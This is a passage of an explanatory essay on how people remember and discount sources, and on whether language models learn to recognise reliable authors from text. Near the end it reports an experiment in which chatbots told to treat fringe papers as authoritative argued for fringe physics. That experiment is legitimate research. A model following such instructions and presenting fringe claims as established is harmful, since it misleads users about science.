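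Working on someone else's idea makes it harder to remember whose it was. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people improved some ideas from an earlier session and only imagined others. A week later, improving an idea had doubled the rate at which they claimed other people's ideas as their own. It made no difference whether they had improved the idea for their own use or for an older adult's, which counts against the explanation that people claim ideas that matter to them. They could instead be remembering the effort they put into an idea and mistaking it for evidence that they came up with it. The same could happen to people who put a chatbot's idea into their own words. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports that distraction and similarity between the sources also affect how often people make this error. A 2013 review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, concludes that the source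 monitoring framework is the most plausible explanation for the research as a whole.

### The sleeper effect

People usually have no reason to distrust the sources of plagiarised ideas and familiar names. But if someone dismisses a claim because she distrusts its source, she may come to believe the claim after forgetting the source. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the *sleeper effect*.

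Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported the best-known early experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). American students read articles on topics such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some were told that an article came from a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the same article came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% or so of those who trusted the source had moved towards the article's view, compared with about 7% of those who didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. The students hadn't ignored the articles they distrusted, since they had learned as much from them as from the others.

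In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people, after a delay, who had made the argument they had heard. The difference in influence between the trusted and the distrusted speaker came back, so forgetting the source doesn't fully explain why it had faded. People still knew something about the source but didn't apply it without a reminder, rather like Jacoby's distracted students.

Later researchers had trouble repeating the result, and by the 1970s some doubted that the effect existed. One difficulty is that the gap between two sources can close simply because people forget both articles. A true sleeper effect requires agreement with the distrusted source to *rise*. A simple model, in the spirit of an explanation that Anthony Pratkanis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues proposed in 1988, shows when it should. Let the message push opinion up by *m* and the distrust pull it down by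 *c*, with the two fading at rates *a* and *b*:

$$A(t) = m e^{-at} - c e^{-bt}$$

Agreement rises at first only if *bc* is greater than *am*, that is, if the distrust initially fades faster than the message in absolute terms. Suppose the message adds 10 points to agreement and its effect halves every four weeks, while the distrust subtracts 8 points and halves every week. Agreement starts at 2 points and reaches about 5 after two weeks, then declines as people forget the message too. If the distrust is weak to begin with, its fading can't offset the fading of the message. If the message is weak, agreement stays low even after the distrust has faded.

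In their meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact. It grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned only after reading it that the source was unreliable.

The last condition is the most informative about source-awareness. A reader who knows in advance that an article is from *Pravda* can argue with it as she reads, or take less of it in. Her distrust then shapes what she learns, so she may not need to remember the source later. If she finds out only at the end, she has already absorbed the arguments and can discount them only while she is thinking of the source.

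### Does understanding a claim already mean accepting it?

Knowing a claim's source in advance may help less than it seems to, if the psychologist Daniel Gilbert is right. Gilbert contrasted two views of belief, which he attributed to Descartes and Spinoza. On Descartes's view, a person first understands a claim and then accepts or rejects it. On Spinoza's, understanding a claim includes accepting it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. If Spinoza's view is correct, a tired or distracted person should end up believing things she has good reason to reject.

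In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990), Gilbert, Krull and Malone had people learn supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A monishna is a star". Shortly after each sentence, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded at that moment and participants had to press a button. They later identified about 55% of the false sentences as false when they had not been interrupted, but only about 35% when they had, often because they called the sentences true instead. The interruption did not harm their memory for true sentences.

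The follow-up, *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), tested whether the error affects decisions. Participants read crime reports in which false statements were printed in red, then recommended a prison sentence. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, undistracted readers recommended about seven years, and readers who had to search for digits at the same time recommended about eleven. When the false statements made the crime sound less serious, both groups recommended about six. The false statements influenced the distracted readers even though they had known while reading that the red text was false.

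Another possible explanation for the Hopi result is that interruption may have made people forget the labels of true and false sentences alike, and they then guessed "true" for most of the sentences whose labels they forgot. They would then make most of their errors on the false sentences, even if they had never believed them. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) argued that the sentences themselves were also a problem, because it is hard to know what to remember about a monishna that isn't a star. When they used statements that were informative even if false, such as ones about whether a person had some common possession, interruption no longer had the effect that Gilbert found.

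Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder addressed the problem of guessing in *Spinoza's Error* (2013). They restated Gilbert's view as the claim that the mind tags only false claims in memory and treats anything untagged as true, while on the alternative view it tags both true and false claims. Participants studied trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Some participants knew in advance how reliable each source was. The researchers then used a multinomial model to separate memory for the source from guessing.

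People who knew in advance how reliable the sources were better remembered which source a statement came from, but only for the two consistent sources. This knowledge helped equally with true and false statements, whether the test came 20 minutes or a week later. If the mind tagged only false statements, the advance knowledge should have helped mainly with those.

The experiment is good evidence that people can store "true" as readily as "false". It is weaker evidence about the first moments of understanding, because nobody interrupted the participants. A person could accept every claim for half a second, reject the false ones and then remember both verdicts equally well. Still, the conclusion that people can't help believing what they read goes beyond the evidence, which supports the narrower practical finding that a distracted reader can be influenced by a statement she knows is false.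 Researchers have since studied a similar question in language models by training them on documents labelled false.

### When people remember the correction

The crime reports labelled their false statements from the start, but in news the correction often comes after the claim. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. When asked why the fire had produced so much smoke, many still mentioned the paint, even though most participants could recall the correction.

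The participants knew that the message had been withdrawn, so this is not source amnesia. But without the message, they had nothing to explain the smoke. They relied on the paint much less when the correction told them that the closet was empty and also gave them another explanation, evidence of arson.

In a meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) found that corrections remove most but not quite all of the influence of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small, a correlation of 0.05 in size, and barely statistically significant. Misinformation persisted more if people had heard it from a credible source or several times, or if the correction came late. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation.

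### From remembering to knowing

An educated person has normally forgotten where they learned most of what they know, such as the fact that apples are edible. Martin Conway and colleagues studied how this happens in *Changes in Memory Awareness During Learning* (1997). Psychology students took multiple-choice tests on their courses and marked whether they *remembered* learning each answer on a particular occasion, *just knew* it, found it familiar or were guessing.

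Soon after a lecture course, the students with the best marks gave more "remember" answers than the others, meaning that they could recall the lecture or the page where they had learned the answer. On a later retest, these same students mostly gave "know" answers, which came without such a memory. Conway and colleagues call this change the *remember-to-know shift*. In courses on research methods, where students learn by applying the same ideas repeatedly, the best students mostly just knew the answers from the start. Knowing an answer without recalling the occasion was a sign of having learned the subject well. However, a "know" answer doesn't prove that the source is permanently forgotten, since a student who no longer thinks of the lecture might still recognise the lecturer's slides.

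The shift looks much like source amnesia from the outside, because in both cases a person gives a correct answer and can't say where it came from. But the student has usually met the fact in several places and seen it fit with others, so the lecture is no longer her main reason for believing it, and she loses little by forgetting where she first heard it. Schacter's patient had only one reason to believe that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats, a stranger's remark a minute earlier.

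Forgetting a claim's source is efficient, as Cosmides and Tooby argue, when other evidence has come to support the claim, but it is a fault when the source was the only evidence. A person who has forgotten her sources can't easily tell which case she is in. The woman who read about the herbal tea may feel sure of the claim because she has come across it five times. If all five pages copied the same anonymous post, she has only one poor source, and she would need to remember where she read the claim to find that out.

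## How do experts discount sources they do not trust?

Suppose the woman finds out that her five pages about the herbal tea all copied one anonymous post. She still has to decide how much weight to give that post, since anonymous people are sometimes right. Probability theory gives a way to calculate the right discount, and psychologists have measured how closely people's judgments match such standards, including the judgments of some people who evaluate sources professionally.

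### How much discount is right?

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model what someone should believe after hearing from a source that may be unreliable. In a simple version, the source tracks the truth with probability *r* and otherwise ignores it, saying yes half the time. If a claim is true, the source says yes with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, which equals (1 + *r*)/2. If the claim is false, the source says yes only when it is ignoring the truth, so the probability is (1 − *r*)/2. By Bayes's theorem, a yes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of these two numbers:

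$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Suppose the woman first thinks there is a 10% chance that the tea weakens her drug, or odds of 1 to 9. A medical reference work with an *r* of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 9, which brings her to 50%. A forum post with an *r* of 0.2 multiplies them by only 1.5, which brings her to 14%. If she has forgotten which of the two she consulted, and either was equally likely, she should use the average *r* of 0.5, which triples the odds and brings her to 25%. That estimate is too low if she read the reference work and too high if she read the post.

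The 25% is lower than the midpoint between 50% and 14% because an endorsement of an unlikely claim is more likely to have come from the post. With these numbers, the post would support the claim 42% of the time and the reference work only 18%. The same logic applies when she knows the source. If the reference work supports a claim to which she gave a 10% chance, the probability that it was tracking the truth on that occasion drops from 80% to 44%. It is reasonable to trust a source less when it contains an implausible claim, but a reader with mistaken beliefs will discount good sources by the same reasoning.

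A source with an *r* of zero doesn't change the odds, so she should ignore it. She has reason to believe the opposite of a source's claim only if the source is wrong more than half the time. Five independent posts with an *r* of 0.2 would each multiply the odds by 1.5, together raising her estimate from 10% to 46%, but five copies of one such post would raise it only to 14% because the copies add no new evidence.

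Some sources also have an interest in a particular answer. If a source that ignores the truth says yes with probability *b*, instead of half the time, a yes multiplies the odds by

$$1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,b}$$

If a drug company tracks the truth with probability 0.8 and otherwise always praises its drug, then *b* is 1 and its praise multiplies the odds by 5 instead of 9. But bad news from the company would be decisive, because it would only give bad news when it was tracking the truth.

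### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure discounting with questions that have numerical answers. A participant gives an initial estimate *i*, sees an adviser's estimate *a*, and then gives a final estimate *f*. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{f - i}{a - i}$$

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives the example of a student who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that an adviser said 1830. If the student settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser's answer, so the weight is 0.27.

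In Yaniv's study, 30 students dated 15 historical events and saw estimates from other students. On average, they gave this advice about a quarter of the weight in their final answers. Although they earned a bonus for accuracy, 28 of the 30 gave the advice less weight than their own opinion. Different habits can produce the same average. A student who adopted the advice outright for a quarter of the questions and ignored it for the rest would score about the same as one who gave it a quarter of the weight every time.

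Advice made the students more accurate, but they would have done better to move further toward it. When two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them partly cancels the errors. In the example, moving halfway would have given a date within two years of the right answer, 1869.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency *egocentric discounting*. In their first study, 25 students gave advice an average weight of 0.29. According to Yaniv's later summary, people in these experiments could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

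Some of this asymmetry is sensible. In the simple model, a source with an *r* of 0.8 is wrong 10% of the time and one with an *r* of 0.2 is wrong 40% of the time. A single error multiplies the odds that the adviser is the poor source by four. A correct answer divides those odds by only 1.5, because poor sources are usually right too. An adviser would need four correct answers to more than make up for one mistake.

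*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Correcting for studies that probably went unpublished lowers these last three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

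A further formula helps show whether these differences are large enough. If two unbiased estimates have independent errors of typical size σ<sub>i</sub> (one's own) and σ<sub>a</sub> (the adviser's), the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

An adviser whose errors are half as large as one's own should get a weight of 0.8, and one whose errors are twice as large should get 0.2. The weights people gave, 0.48 and 0.32, are much closer together. This suggests that people told about a source's quality adjust in the right direction but too little. The figures can't prove that the adjustment is too small, because a label such as "novice" doesn't specify the size of anyone's errors.

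### Epistemic vigilance

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. This fits his finding that people who knew more about a subject discounted advice more, since they could presumably think of more reasons for their own answer.

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and six colleagues start, like Cosmides and Tooby, from the danger that speakers may be lying or mistaken. They argue that humans evolved mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the content fits what they already believe. Sperber and his colleagues reject Gilbert's view that understanding a claim means accepting it. They think that a listener trusts the speaker provisionally in order to understand the claim, and comes to believe it only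 if vigilance gives no reason for doubt.

Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues that when people take advice, some bias towards their own beliefs makes evolutionary sense, because other people's messages, unlike their own minds, may not work for their benefit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that participants who would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice also live in a world where trusting too readily can be very harmful.

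If vigilance explains the discount, participants must have brought their caution with them as a habit, because Yaniv's advisers were anonymous students who had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Another explanation is that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons. An experimenter could separate the two by telling some participants that the adviser shares their bonus. This should move them further toward the advice if they fear deception, but make little difference if they discount it because they can't see the reasons. Giving other participants the adviser's reasons would be less informative, because reasons also help a vigilant listener check the content.

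### Historians and fact-checkers

Experts judge sources more actively than students who are given a number by a stranger. In *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), the psychologist Sam Wineburg asked eight historians and eight able high-school students to think aloud while they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. In 98% of cases, the historians checked who had written a document, and when, before reading it, compared with 31% for the students. A historian reading a British officer's statement about who fired first would consider that the officer had reason to blame the other side, while a student would take in only the statement. The students tended to trust a school textbook, which the historians ranked near the bottom. Several of the historians didn't specialise in American history, so part of their advantage must have come from a general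 way of reading.

That way of reading did not carry over well to the internet. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Only half of the historians did, and most of the students preferred the College.

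The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and studied it as they would a document, noticing its layout, references and official-sounding name. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It works because an organisation has much more control over how it looks on its own site than over how others describe it.

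The historians had learned to find out who wrote a document, but their sense of which cues to trust came from archives, where few documents are designed to pass as something else. An expert's tacit sense of a source may mislead her when she moves to a medium where signs of quality are easy to imitate. Lateral reading depends less on such a sense, and people can learn it without years of practice because its steps can be written down.

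### Physicians and drug-company trials

Historians' documents differ in more than their authors. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues did this with summaries of invented drug trials in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012).

The team sent the summaries to 503 American internists, and 269 took part. The summaries described three drugs, such as "lampytinib", in trials of high, medium or low quality. Quality depended on factors such as the number of patients, how many dropped out, and whether they were assigned to treatments at random, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical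 research agency), or listed no funder.

The physicians recognised the better trials and were more willing to prescribe drugs supported by them. But whatever a trial's quality, they trusted it less if a company had paid for it. They also rated its methods as less rigorous than identical methods in a trial without company funding. NEJM Clinician reports that they had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding.

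Some discount is justified, because trials funded by drug companies report favourable results more often than others do, but it is less clear that the discount should be the same for every trial. Good methods leave a sponsor less room to influence the result, so a rigorous trial should be discounted less. According to Kesselheim, quoted by Medical Xpress (2012), physicians marked down high-quality and low-quality trials to a similar degree. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published Kesselheim's study, objected to the physicians' scepticism in an editorial called *Believe the Data*. But there is a reason to be sceptical of even a rigorous trial, because a summary of it can't show whether the company ran other trials and left them unpublished.

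Two European experiments found no such discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real company-funded trials, all favourable to the drug. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) used summaries written for the experiment, describing a trial of an invented antipsychotic.

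| Experiment | Participants | Knew the aim? | Company funding compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 internists | Yes | NIH funding, or no funder named | Lower |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 general practitioners | No | No funder named | 0.2 points higher out of 10, not significant |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 psychiatrists | No | No funder named | 0.1 points lower out of 10, not significant |

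The most obvious difference is that Kesselheim's physicians knew the study was about funding and the European doctors did not. Thinking about who paid for a trial may have affected how Kesselheim's physicians judged it. The comparisons differed too. A doctor who reads about a new drug and sees no funder may assume that a company paid, so naming the company would tell her nothing new. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues also designed their experiment to detect only a large effect. When the summary listed the researchers' financial ties as well as the funder, confidence fell by 0.4 points, but a fall of 1.3 was within the margin of error.

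After rating the summary, the Dutch psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at 8.0 out of 10 on average. Even those who agreed most strongly didn't rate the company-funded version lower. Like Jacoby's distracted students, the psychiatrists seem not to have used the relevant knowledge they had.

The psychiatrists were more sceptical of good news, rating the trial's credibility at 4.3 when the new drug did better than an existing one and 5.1 when it did no better. A doctor reasoning by the model above would be especially ready to believe a company that reported a disappointing result. Tijdink and colleagues found no sign of this, as the preference for disappointing results was the same whoever had funded the trial. The psychiatrists had apparently learned that published trials generally make treatments look better than they are, and applied that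 lesson to every source alike. Those with research experience gave lower ratings overall, and those who had recently received money from a drug company, only 14 people, gave higher ones.

### Judges who could not ignore what they heard

Judges know that they must disregard some evidence. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave hypothetical cases to 265 American judges. Some of the judges read an extra piece of information that the law told them to disregard, such as a private conversation between a client and his lawyer, and the others did not. If the judges who read it had ignored it, both groups would have made similar decisions.

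The judges often did not disregard the information. The private conversation, an alleged rape victim's sexual history and a demand made during settlement talks all affected their decisions. However, the judges did disregard a confession that the police had obtained after denying the suspect a lawyer. They also judged whether the police had been entitled to search without being swayed by what they found.

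These failures resemble those of Gilbert's distracted readers, who gave longer prison sentences because of statements they knew were false. But the judges had a harder task in one respect. The law excludes a client's conversations with his lawyer to keep them private, even though what he says in them may well be true. A judge who reads in one that the client lied must decide the case as if she didn't know, whereas a physician who doubts a company's clinical trial only has to give it the weight it deserves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people struggle to set aside information they believe, but weaker evidence that they fail to discount sources they distrust.

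### How physicists know what not to read

In these experiments, people had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Working scientists mostly judge sources earlier, when they decide what to read. After an unusual paper reached him in 2010, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists make this decision (*Rejecting knowledge claims*).

The paper's author, whom Collins calls John Clapham, argued that the billion-dollar effort to detect gravitational waves could not succeed. The detectors compare beams of light that travel through a vacuum, and Clapham claimed they would register nothing unless the light passed through a material. He worked in a university physics department and published in a physics journal. One specialist said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

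Collins emailed the paper to a dozen physicists in the field and asked what they would normally do with it. Ten replied, and none would study it further. None had come across it. One had heard of the author, and two had heard of the journal, which they described as an outlet for papers that couldn't get published elsewhere. Only one thought he could reject the argument on technical grounds alone, and his calculations rested on assumptions that Clapham disputed.

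From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight things that told against the paper:

- Training had taught the physicists to look at certain journals and pass over others.
- The style was wrong in ways that were hard to describe. One physicist felt that the summary was "protesting too much".
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had not met this argument, or others like it, from him.
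- He had achieved little that they recognised.
- The paper and the journal mostly cited and published the same few people. One physicist called it "only lightly coupled to the rest of reality".
- It attacked the theory of relativity, in a way most physicists had stopped taking seriously decades earlier.

In 2015, detectors of the kind Clapham had dismissed registered gravitational waves. The physicists had judged this paper correctly, although one success can't show how often such judgements are right. They also hadn't claimed to be certain, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". Deciding not to read a paper is easier to justify than deciding that it is false. Another physicist kept a folder of about 800 papers that he wanted to read and hadn't, so even if a paper had a small chance of being important, he would have had hundreds of better prospects to read first.

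This skill is partly tacit. The physicists could name most of the items on the list when Collins asked, but they could not have written down the standard behind each one. For example, "I have never heard of him" counts against an author only if the reader knows whom she should have heard of. Collins notes that the physicists objected to how often Clapham cited himself, but one of them pointed out that Collins's own paper had a similar rate, so no simple limit on self-citation would separate the two.

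Collins used himself to test how far the skill depends on belonging to the community. He had studied these physicists for decades and, according to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), could take part in their technical conversations by the late 1990s. He called this ability to discuss a science without practising it *interactional expertise*. Yet he too had never heard of Clapham or the journal, and he didn't know enough about physics to tell whether that mattered. He could use only the last item, the attack on relativity. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

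Collins sent everyone the same paper, so he could not measure which cues changed anyone's mind. People's reports of their own reasons are an uncertain guide. The participants who anticipated electric shocks, for example, named the wrong syllables. A physicist may likewise recognise a bad paper from its first paragraph and find the reasons afterwards. Collins could have tested the effect of the source by sending some of the physicists Clapham's paper under a respected journal's name and others an orthodox paper under Clapham's name, much as Kesselheim's team changed the funder but kept the trial the same.

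### Are experts just following prestige?

Several items on Collins's list concern reputation more than physics, so one could object that experts use crude cues and call them judgement. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with fairly cheap equipment, and his colleagues eventually rejected the claim. Because he was well established, however, they still replied formally to some of his later unorthodox papers, which they would otherwise have ignored, though not to one in 1996. How far evidence alone settled the original dispute is controversial. Collins and the historian of physics Allan Franklin gave conflicting accounts of it, and *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground between them.

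Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested the influence of prestige in 1982. They resubmitted 12 articles by psychologists at leading American departments to the journals that had already published them, using invented authors and institutions. Three journals detected the resubmission. Eight of the other nine rejected the article, often citing serious flaws in its methods. The result doesn't isolate the effect of prestige, because these journals turned down most submissions and Peters and Ceci sent back no articles under famous names for comparison.

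For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited thousands of researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known younger colleague. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some only the colleague's and some neither. Of those who saw the colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw the laureate's.

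An author's name can be legitimate evidence, because a reviewer can't check everything in a paper and the author's record helps predict how careful the unchecked parts are. But the reviewers had the whole paper in front of them, so the name should have mattered much less to them than to a physicist deciding whether to open an email. It is hard to believe that the name justified nearly tripling the rejection rate. The physicians who rated a trial's methods as weaker because a company had paid for it made a similar mistake. They let the source affect their reading of evidence they could assess directly, and would count the source twice if they then also discounted the conclusion.

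Relying on reputation also makes experts' judgments less independent of one another. Collins considered ten replies enough because he took each physicist to represent a view the group shared. If he is right, their agreement about Clapham is much weaker evidence than ten independent verdicts would be, for the same reason that five copies of a forum post count as one. Cues drawn from a community's habits are easy to use and often accurate, but when they are wrong, they can mislead the whole community at once.

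### Could a machine learn this from text?

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models may not learn what physicists know to ignore, because the models learn from documents. On their account, scientists learn to separate serious work from fringe work mainly by talking within small groups of experts, and models don't take part in those conversations.

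Collins's best example of what writing leaves out is a dispute over the AIDS drug AZT. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" online about the dangers of AZT, which other countries used to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Mainstream scientists had virtually no disagreement about this short-term use, but a few outsiders kept publishing against it in fringe journals, so the controversy seemed unresolved to someone who knew only the papers. Experts usually stop writing about a claim when they stop taking it seriously, so the documents that remain may come mostly from its supporters.

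Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from text alone. If few documents discuss detectors without a vacuum, and few cite fringe journals, the model will give such material a low probability. But they argue that physicists would not accept this as a substitute for judgement, because it would also exclude every new idea before many people had written about it.

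The reply shows that rarity is a poor measure of merit, but a model need not rely on rarity alone. Much of what the physicists noticed about Clapham was in writing. One looked up his publications online, another skimmed the journal's website, and four commented on the citations. A new researcher's paper may be as obscure as a crank's, but the two differ in style, in what they cite and in who cites them. Talk alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Collins has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in tests where judges compared his answers with a real physicist's, but he still couldn't use most of the cues on his list. He and Thorne say he lacked an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. A model trained on the written record has read far more widely in physics than he has, though reading is only part of an apprenticeship.

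Experiments by Collins's group bear on the question only indirectly. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. The answers would have looked the same whether they came from weighing the sources, repeating the majority view or following corrections added by the models' developers. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues later built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. One set concerned gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, a number in physics that no theory yet explains.

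Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether a mathematical formula could express the constant, the unmodified model answered that no valid one was known, and the physicists gave it 7 and 8. The altered version offered several formulas and got zero from both. But Collins and colleagues had instructed the altered chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Their demonstration shows how easily someone can make a model argue fluently for fringe science, but not whether the model could tell what kind of papers it was reading, because the instructions would have led it to give the same answers either way.

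The unmodified model's good answers leave the same uncertainty. Collins and colleagues attribute them to the dominance of mainstream science in online material about technical subjects. To find out whether a model has anything like the physicists' skill, researchers would need to test it on claims where the majority view gives no guidance, such as those in two equally obscure papers, one by a careful newcomer and one by a crank. The model could tell the papers apart only if it had learned the written signs of each kind, and it would learn those signs in pretraining only if they helped it predict text.

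## Does predicting text teach a model to recognise sources?

The signs that separate a careful newcomer from a crank can help a model predict text, because the two go on to write different things. A paper that opens with an attack on relativity is more likely to continue with complaints about closed-minded journals than with a table of measurements. In pretraining, a model predicts each word from the preceding ones, and it will do this better if it can infer from them what kind of author is writing.

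### Why a good predictor should infer the author

Probability theory splits the prediction into two parts:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, s)$$

The sum runs over the possible kinds of source *s*. The first factor is how likely each kind is given the text so far, which amounts to source recognition. The second is how likely a source of that kind is to produce the continuation.

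Suppose a model reads the sentence about the herbal tea, which is equally likely to come from a reference work or a forum post. A citation follows it 60% of the time in a reference work and 5% of the time in a forum post. A model that can't tell the two sources apart should give a citation a probability of 32.5%. If bad spelling earlier in the text makes a forum post 95% likely, a model that uses this clue should lower the probability to about 8%. When no citation follows, the model that used the spelling gave the correct outcome a probability of 92%, compared with 67.5% for the other model. Training rewards this improvement without anyone telling the model what a forum is.

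Andreas (2022) makes this argument about authors' beliefs and goals in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He imagines a text that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, a model has to guess what else a person with that belief would say, even though few documents in its training data express the belief.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each article was a list of ten propositions by a single author, with no indication of the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

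That is probably close to the best possible score. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, an author who believes both will start with five propositions from the same set one time in 16. Even a perfect reader would misclassify those authors, so it would be right 97.9% of the time. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for one type of author, it wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time.

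Real authors differ enough for the argument to apply to them too. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on each of eight authors' works. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. A model trained on all the books would therefore predict text better if it could identify the author.

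The argument covers only differences that show in the text. If a fabricated report of a clinical trial reads exactly like an honest one, telling them apart doesn't help a model predict the report's text. The model could learn of the fraud only from other documents that mention it.

### Types of speaker

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group sources into types, called *personas*. Learning about sources one at a time would not give a model a general sense of reliability, because no source is right about everything. Truthful sources such as the BBC and the American public health agency CDC tend to share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that has learned this pattern could recognise whether an unfamiliar text fits it. This would help explain why a model's activations carry information about which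 statements are true, even though its training data doesn't label statements as true or false.

Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early chatbot, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used a linear probe on Alpaca's activations as it read each question to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 0.65 out of 1, which is better than guessing, but it may have detected a false assumption in the question rather than a type of speaker.

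They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. Its rate of truthful answers to the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not improve it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

However, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that Alpaca could take on an unreliable type of speaker is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could take on a reliable one.

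In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the training data completely, training small models on equations from named speakers. Each operator had a right meaning, such as addition, and a wrong one, such as subtraction. In one version, some speakers were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. In the other, speakers were right about different operators, so no group of speakers was reliable across all of them.

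The models then completed equations that paired speakers with an operator they had never seen those speakers use. In the first version, they gave right answers for reliable speakers and wrong answers for unreliable ones. In the second, their answers showed no clear pattern. Models can extend a speaker's record to new topics if speakers who are reliable on one topic tend to be reliable on others. But these models were given each speaker's name, while a model trained on web text often has to infer who is speaking.

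### Recognising a source is not distrusting it

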